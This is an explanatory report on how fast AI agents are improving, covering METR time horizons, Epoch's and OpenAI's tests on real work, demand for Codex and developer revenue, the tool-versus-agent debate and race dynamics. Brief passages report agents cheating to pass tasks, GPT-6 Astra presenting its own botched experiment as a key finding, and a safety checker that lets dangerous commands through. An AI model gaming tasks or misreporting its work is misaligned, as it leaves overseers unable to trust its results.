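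On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It presents new evidence on public models, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and warns that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

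### How far to trust the estimates

The human times are the weakest part of the method. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for the newest models. When a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, its results leave little data for fitting the curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra herself doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

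Choices in the analysis matter more for the same reason. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. Correcting it in March lowered some of these horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The January estimates in the table above predate this correction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allows for errors in METR's human times. If those times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Including failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same proportion and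 doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an "intersection-based" horizon, the task length at which the success rates of people and the AI cross. This definition is much less stable than METR's usual one. METR's human testers often fail long tasks too, so the two curves may hardly cross at all, which can produce absurd figures like the one in the title. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this definition would be only 35.9 minutes. Both definitions depend on human baselines that METR has acknowledged were not strongly incentivised.

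A tenfold increase in time horizon may also mean different things at different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

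This probably explains part of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were passing through the easy range, but it can't explain the later growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both above 30 minutes, the estimate rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. Lowering the later figure by 20% would lengthen the doubling time only to about 130 days.

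Cheating also makes the estimates uncertain. If reviewers decide that an agent cheated to pass a task, counting the run as a success would credit the agent with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have been able to do the task without cheating. There are so few long tasks that a handful of these decisions can noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

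There is good evidence that the horizon on this kind of task has grown very quickly. The evidence for any particular number above about 16 hours is much weaker, so a claim that one recent model has a 20-hour horizon and a rival has a 30-hour one deserves little weight.

### Three minutes without written reasoning

In a 2026 study, GPT-5.5 answering without any written reasoning could complete tasks that take a person about three minutes. The length of tasks that models can complete this way has been doubling roughly once a year.

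The restriction is severe because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, and if it must answer straight away, it has nowhere to put an intermediate result. A person multiplying two three-digit numbers in their head has a similar problem, and a pencil helps even though it adds no knowledge of arithmetic. Written reasoning helps the model in a similar way, because each step goes into the context, where the model can read it back and build on it.

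Tools give a model outside information that no amount of reasoning could supply, such as the fact that the invoice test in the online shop failed.

A 40-hour working week is 800 times as long as three minutes, but this doesn't make agents 800 times as capable as chat models. One reason is that the three-minute figure describes a deliberately handicapped model. A chat model can write out its reasoning before it answers, so the figure understates what a person gets from an ordinary chat.

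The tasks differ too. A model can answer immediately only if the answer is short, while many of METR's tasks require the agent to change files and run programs, which even a very capable model couldn't do without tools. METR has found that horizons vary widely between fields and expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so three-minute horizons on different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Even within METR's set, Fithian's result implies that three-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI.

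The comparison also mixes generations of models. The working week belongs to GPT-6 Astra, and METR listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 in May.

The difference in growth rates is more informative than the ratio, because a constant error in the human times would cancel out. The horizon without written reasoning doubles each year, while METR's grows about sevenfold at its revised rate since 2023. If both rates held, the ratio between them would grow about three and a half times each year. Models appear to be improving faster at using many steps than at working without written reasoning, although differences between the tasks could explain some of this.

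### The same model in two scaffolds

Testing the same model with different scaffolds shows more clearly what the surrounding software contributes. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

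The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version, which is higher than Astra's 70.3% but lower than the 100% Astra scored with a setup built around it. The 100% doesn't show that Astra is the better model at these puzzles, since Fable might also score higher with a setup of its own.

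A standard setup treats developers equally and shows how well a model works with software that wasn't designed for it. An adapted setup may better reflect the product customers will use, since they usually get a model inside its developer's own scaffold. But it may also include help that suits one test and wouldn't be useful for other work.

Changing the scaffold doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran three models on the revised tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other, and the other two models also barely changed. The differences were larger on the original tasks, where GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6 in Inspect. One likely reason the scaffold mattered more on ARC-AGI-3 is that the 100% run used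 one adapted for a particular developer's models, while METR switched between two general-purpose setups.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

For most of METR's original tasks, a program can check whether the agent succeeded, but real work often can't be checked this way. METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks and much worse when someone judges the result as a whole.

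METR also warns that its task times for humans resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer with no background in the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of what the older tasks leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

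Models are also getting better at this kind of work. METR rates designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, though a design can be competent and still not be one a researcher would choose to run. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

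Company records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of assignments that agents finished without human help.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

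The success rate also depended heavily on the task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

With each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the formula above gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for the October figures, about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. The March figures give about 50 minutes, which would mean the horizon was doubling every five months. These estimates are rough, because the curve is fitted to only two bands and the March horizon lies below both of them. Still, agents seem far less reliable on OpenAI's real assignments than on METR's tasks, while improving at a fairly similar pace.

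Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the company data more pessimistically. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons based on METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend implies. The 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon lags if agents start to succeed at harder tasks but still make mistakes on easier ones.

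Naam estimates each model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than using METR's direct measurements. His ratios therefore include the errors in that conversion. The two sides also define success differently. An assignment that needed one small correction from a person doesn't count as finished without help, even if the agent did most of the work. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as showing how long a job an agent can take over, but that reading misuses the chart, as METR explains on its own page.

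The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, where a paying client wants a finished product. Human evaluators compare each result with one from a paid professional, and the agent succeeds only if its version is at least as good. A chat model that can only describe a building or a video would fail nearly all of these projects.

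The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models account for only part of the rise. The sixfold increase is large, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about 84% of projects.

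### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which covers tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools. Graders check the result against a list of requirements that Epoch would expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be comfortable automating the task.

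In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

The errors show why 65% doesn't mean that an agent does 65% of the job. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have needed to understand the experiment to find the mistake. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, where an Epoch designer made a clean one.

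Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks. The 17-point gap suggests that the index misses much of what makes a model useful to Epoch.

Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular problem for an agent that has to review its own work before handing it over.

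Models can fail in these ways and still score very high on benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The models in Epoch's test did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring judgement. Developers can train models most effectively on work that a program can check, so the skills that are easiest to measure often improve fastest.

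Part of the explanation is that a benchmark usually reports an average, while an employer needs the whole piece of work to be acceptable. Small failure rates compound across requirements just as they do across steps. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of individual criteria of any model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

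Epoch's finding also depends on the tasks it chooses and the standard it sets. Epoch is one small organisation with its own taste in charts and research, and another employer might have accepted some of the work it rejected. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, future models could do a growing share of its work and still fail every task left in the test.

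## Why do frontier developers compete to build agents?

An agent is worth buying if it saves its user more than it costs, even if it falls short of Epoch's standard, and a customer who uses an agent consumes far more computing than one who chats. This demand is the best-documented reason why frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, work so hard on agents. They also expect agents to speed up their own research, and each has reason to fear that a rival will build such agents first. The companies' headline numbers make the evidence on whether agents speed up research look clearer than it is.

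### Codex and its three groups of users

The fullest data on demand for agents come from OpenAI's June 2026 study of Codex by Johnston and colleagues, which covers much more than how often the product calls tools. All six authors list an OpenAI affiliation, two of the academics worked on it as paid contractors, and the reviewers included Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. OpenAI benefits if agents look popular, but outsiders don't have these data, and some of the results are unfavorable to Codex.

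The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. To find out how far Codex had replaced chat, the researchers counted the output tokens (the text the models generated) in Codex and ChatGPT over 28 days, separately for individuals on personal plans, organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
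|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because people who use Codex use it heavily. The figures imply that an individual Codex user generates at least 20 times as many tokens there as the average individual does in ChatGPT. In organisations, the figure is about eight to ten times. Some of this difference is self-selection, since the heaviest users tend to switch first.

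Codex's share of tokens makes agents look more widespread than they are. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produces 88.3% of all tokens, but the average engineer produces only 26.8% of their own tokens with it. For legal staff, the figures are 17.6% and 1.9%. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) puts Codex at 64% of enterprise customers' tokens but acknowledges that longer tasks produce more output, so the share reflects task size as well as how often people use the agent.

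The growth rates outside programming need similar care, because they start from almost nothing and most people who use AI still only chat with it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of users who aren't developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations from August 2025 to early June 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, the share of organisations' users who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025.

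People are also giving Codex bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A language model estimated these times from a small sample of requests, so OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. They also measure what people asked for, which may be quite different from what Codex finished.

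OpenAI presents its own staff as an early example of what happens when cost, access and training are no longer obstacles. The company doesn't limit how much they use. Even among its lawyers and recruiters, the share of tokens produced with Codex rose from about 20% to about 75% within a month in the spring of 2026. OpenAI was running an internal campaign to adopt Codex that month, including training sessions, so the rise reflects management's efforts as much as demand. A law firm might never see a similar rise if its managers are indifferent and its clients object to an agent reading their files.

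### What an agent's user pays for

Reading speed limits how much a person can use a chat model. Someone who read replies for eight hours at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. Agent use doesn't have this limit, because an agent keeps working while the user sleeps or does something else. One long task can use millions of tokens because the agent resends its history at every step.

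A user can also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more at the same time at least once. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, while the median employee got two and a half hours on 11 June.

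Heavy use of agents is expensive. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges outside programmers. One in ten used more than $7,000. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people on Anthropic's enterprise plan who don't write code average less than $75 a month. With 21 working days in a month, OpenAI's median researcher uses about 170 times as much. This shows how much computing one person can use once agents are part of the job, but not what a customer would pay, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own use.

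A flat monthly fee works badly for agents because the heaviest users can cost more to serve than they pay. OpenAI describes subscriptions and usage-based pricing as ways to let customers spend more as they find more value. When customers pay by the token, the developer's sales grow the longer an agent works.

Anthropic is the clearest example of how much a company can earn this way. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT, but about 80% of Anthropic's business comes from enterprises. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI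 revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two totals aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

Journalists mostly credit coding agents for Anthropic's rise. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise revenue after Anthropic's coding tool went viral. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* also credits demand for coding, along with the company's Mythos cybersecurity model.

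It is hard to say how much of developers' revenue comes from agents. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and growing. That is about 5% of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, but it excludes agents that other companies build on Claude and pay for by the token, which could easily bring in more. Agents' true share of Anthropic's revenue is therefore probably well above 5%.

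Selling more computing also means buying more of it. Anthropic's last two quarters show the effect:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing it rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. The third quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in the adjusted margin is more informative than the loss, because the adjusted margin excludes both those charges and pay in shares.

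OpenAI is in a worse position, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. That loss includes spending on new models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI loses money on each customer. Despite strong demand, though, OpenAI's revenue hasn't yet covered the cost of staying ahead.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Contracts on this scale require customers who use an enormous amount of computing, and people asking a chatbot simple questions won't use enough. The contracts are partly a response to demand for agents, but they also give Anthropic a strong reason to increase that demand.

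Developers also have to keep competing for the customers they already have. Axios found that corporate IT departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. Within about six months, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic, and OpenAI soon closed much of the gap with GPT-5.5 and Codex. Lower prices and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, which Nolan suggests may reflect competitors' price cuts. Because customers can switch so easily, revenue goes to whichever developer has the best agent that quarter, and even a slightly late release can be expensive.

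### ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users

Releasing an agent doesn't guarantee demand for it. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use a browser to build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information, it peaked around its launch at about four million weekly users among paying subscribers. That was 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly.

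A few months later, fewer than one million paying subscribers used the agent each week. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The usage figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the effort, who thought people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent in a browser. That fits what happened to Codex. A programmer has a list of bugs to fix and tests to check the fixes, so they know what to ask for first and can quickly tell whether the agent did it properly. Someone shopping for dinner may find it easier to click the buttons themselves than to explain what they want and then check the basket.

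The models were also weaker then, with o3's time horizon at only about two hours even on software tasks. So the decline leaves open whether people would want a general agent that works well. But it is evidence that releasing an agent isn't enough to attract many users, and the low spending by Anthropic's non-coding users suggests that this problem hasn't entirely gone away.

Developers have responded by adding agents to the apps people already use. Anthropic began merging Cowork into its main Claude app, and Rijo reports that, according to the company's prospectus, users could now go from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. Users no longer have to decide to try an agent. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its launch.

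OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work a year after ChatGPT Agent, despite the earlier product's decline. Current demand outside programming probably can't explain the launch by itself. The company seems to be betting that better models will create the demand, and it doesn't want to be the one without a product when they do.

### Agents that work on AI research

The most powerful incentive may be the prospect of using agents to build better agents, which could make a small lead grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that AI which improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Prospectuses have to list what could go wrong, so a sentence in one doesn't prove what the founders believe. Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much their agents contribute to AI development.

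OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It released the figure alongside an announcement that it had met its target of an automated "research intern". Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures running time, so it doesn't show that each researcher has gained three extra colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the figure equals 24.8 hours of combined agent time for every eight hours of human work, including subagents and agents running in parallel. An agent that spends six hours on a bad idea adds six hours to the total. A faster agent that finishes the same work in half the time would lower it.

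Agents also still need people to intervene. During the six months OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Another model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks whose outcome that model couldn't determine. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

There are signs that agents help OpenAI's researchers. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although it also had far more computing power by then. Researchers posted fewer requests in an internal technical support channel, and one support team stopped holding office hours. The end of office hours is fairly persuasive evidence, because a team is unlikely to cancel them just to improve a statistic. But it is evidence that agents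 fix infrastructure problems, not that they have good research ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

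The share of code written by AI depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated it at 90% or more, including scripts and experiments that never reach the main codebase. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that AI was already writing 90% of the code on many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that a minority of teams had reached that level and that the company-wide average for merged code was nearer 50%. The later figure of 80% may well be right, but it measures only who wrote the lines, and a person may have decided what nearly all of them should do.

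Staff estimates don't settle how much AI increases researchers' output. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's controlled tests are more convincing because they compare results instead of effort. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that a real training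 run should not be expected to speed up as much.

Another test involved the open problem in AI safety of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and ideal supervision. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

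Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. In 64% of cases, a judge, also a Claude model, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

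Even a huge improvement in one activity can do little for the whole, for a reason that Anthropic itself raises. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)
```

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose writing code took half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8.

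| Share of the work that gets faster | Overall speedup if that part is 8 times faster | Overall speedup if it is 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 14.5 times |

Making agents far better at coding matters a great deal at 95% but hardly at all at 50%, because at 50% people would still spend as long as before on everything else. The law probably explains why engineers can merge eight times as much code without research moving eight times as fast. Anthropic has found that human code review is a new bottleneck, and that its staff have more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

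Measuring progress directly would mean tracking how quickly the finished models improve. METR (2026) points out that this measure always lags, because a model's abilities only become visible once it exists, and that anyone using it has to separate the agents' contribution from that of people and additional computing. Time horizons have been growing faster since 2024, as one would expect if agents were speeding up research, but developers have also bought much more computing over that time.

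The published figures are good evidence that agents now do a lot of the work inside these companies, but weaker evidence about how much sooner the next model will arrive. Even if it is unclear how large that speedup is, a developer that thinks its rivals have a decent chance of getting a compounding advantage has reason to seek the same advantage first.

### Do tools turn into agents?

People argued about whether AI would take the form of agents long before anyone could sell one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research institute, which worried about highly intelligent AI systems pursuing their own goals. He thought it had neglected an obvious alternative, which he called tool AI.

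Karnofsky described tools and agents as both starting by calculating the action that would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a good route and lets the driver ask for another, but doesn't try to get the driver to the destination.

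On this view, intelligence and autonomy are separate. A system could be extremely good at planning and still leave people to carry out its plans, and they could reject any that looked dangerous. Karnofsky also thought that people normally built software this way, and that the dangerous kind of AI was therefore far from inevitable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that displaying a plan doesn't make it safe if its readers can't foresee what it would do. A 400-page design for a new drug is harder to check than a route across town.

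Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He granted that tools might be safer but argued that agents would outcompete them. One reason is that a person who has to approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will beat one that doesn't.

Branwen's other reason applies even if nobody minds waiting. He argued that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can decide which data to look at, how long to think about a question, which experiment to run or which program to call will learn more and give better answers than one that passively takes what it is given. If he is right, an AI that can only give advice will give worse advice than one that can also act.

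Much of what has happened since supports him. Models do much better when they can reason at length, and the coding agent in the online shop found the invoice problem only because it could run a test. ChatGPT began as a tool in Karnofsky's sense and gained web browsing within four months.

The economic argument has more exceptions. Removing the person makes economic sense when mistakes are easy to find and undo, as they usually are in programming. It makes less sense when one mistake can cost more than a year of approvals. OpenAI's researchers still have to step in on most of their longer tasks, even though they have strong reasons to leave the agents alone. But human oversight can also be nominal. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request, which nearly eliminates Karnofsky's distinction between reporting an action and taking it.

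Karnofsky was right that intelligence and autonomy are separate. But this makes it hard to keep a model as just a tool, because anyone with access to it can turn it into an agent by adding a short loop of code. A developer that refused to sell agents would also have to stop its customers from building them.

Yoshua Bengio thinks developers should build non-agentic systems instead of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Michael Cohen and others, proposes one called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. When the evidence fits several theories, the system is supposed to assign some probability to each instead of settling on one. Its training doesn't reward it for pleasing people or achieving anything in the world, because Bengio and his co-authors think such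 training can lead to deception and self-preservation. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea.

Branwen's objection applies fully to one proposed use of Scientist AI, helping human scientists. If choosing experiments and tools makes a system better at research, Scientist AI would be at a disadvantage against systems that do so. A customer could also make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having ordinary software carry out the answers.

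The other use is as a guardrail. The system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. This use seems more promising than the first because it doesn't require tools to beat agents in the market. Claude Code's auto mode already works in a roughly similar way, but its checker is an ordinary language model and lets some dangerous commands through. It isn't yet known whether a checker built on Bengio's principles would do better, because the 2025 paper describes a plan and has no working system to compare.

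### Followers a few months behind

No frontier developer is close to five years ahead of its competitors, a lead that would give it time to wait for better safeguards or for customers to catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

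The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer delay in cybersecurity in October.

Agents can improve a lot in three months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind would have about 56% of the leader's horizon, or about 22 hours compared with 40. A model six months behind would have about 13 hours. This assumes that followers are as far behind on long tasks as they are on general benchmarks. They may be further behind, since Epoch found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely on real work.

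Comparing public models also understates the lead, because developers sometimes withhold their best ones. Anthropic did so in April, when it revealed the abilities of its Claude Mythos model before releasing it. A follower that is three months behind the public frontier may be much further behind the models the leaders use in their own research.

Developers behind the frontier still put pressure on the leaders. An open-weight model that does a job well enough gives customers a cheaper option, so the leaders can charge a high price only for work that these models can't yet do. That range of work keeps shifting, and if a leader stopped improving its agents for six months, free open-weight models would be able to do much of what its product does.

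Developers and governments often describe this pressure in terms of China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In its March 2025 proposals for that plan, OpenAI argued that America would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't. In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, used the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. China is a real competitor, but mentioning it is also convenient, and each company's conclusion suited its own business or existing views.

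Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in frontier AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. The petition says that no company can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

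Anthropic makes the same argument about itself. It could pause immediately, but it believes this would mostly change which developer was in front. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. Formal models of races describe this situation, in which each developer would prefer that everyone slowed down but none wants to go first.

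The argument is weak in assuming that followers would keep moving at the same speed if the leader stopped, because followers learn a great deal from leaders. They can study published methods, copy popular products, and train on text that the leading models generate. Without a leader to follow, the next developer might need much longer than three months to catch up, and longer still to go further. But Anthropic and OpenAI can't rely much on this delay, because their closest rivals are each other and Google, and all three can build new models without anyone to copy.

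## Does competition make developers trade safety for speed?

If pausing mostly lets a rival take the lead, a developer also has a reason to cut any safety work that slows it down. Formal models show that competition can have this effect, although some predict restraint once the danger is high enough. There is much less evidence on how companies behave. In 2026, frontier developers and their staff called for a slower pace and agreed to more safety checks, but no developer promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

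### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

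Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

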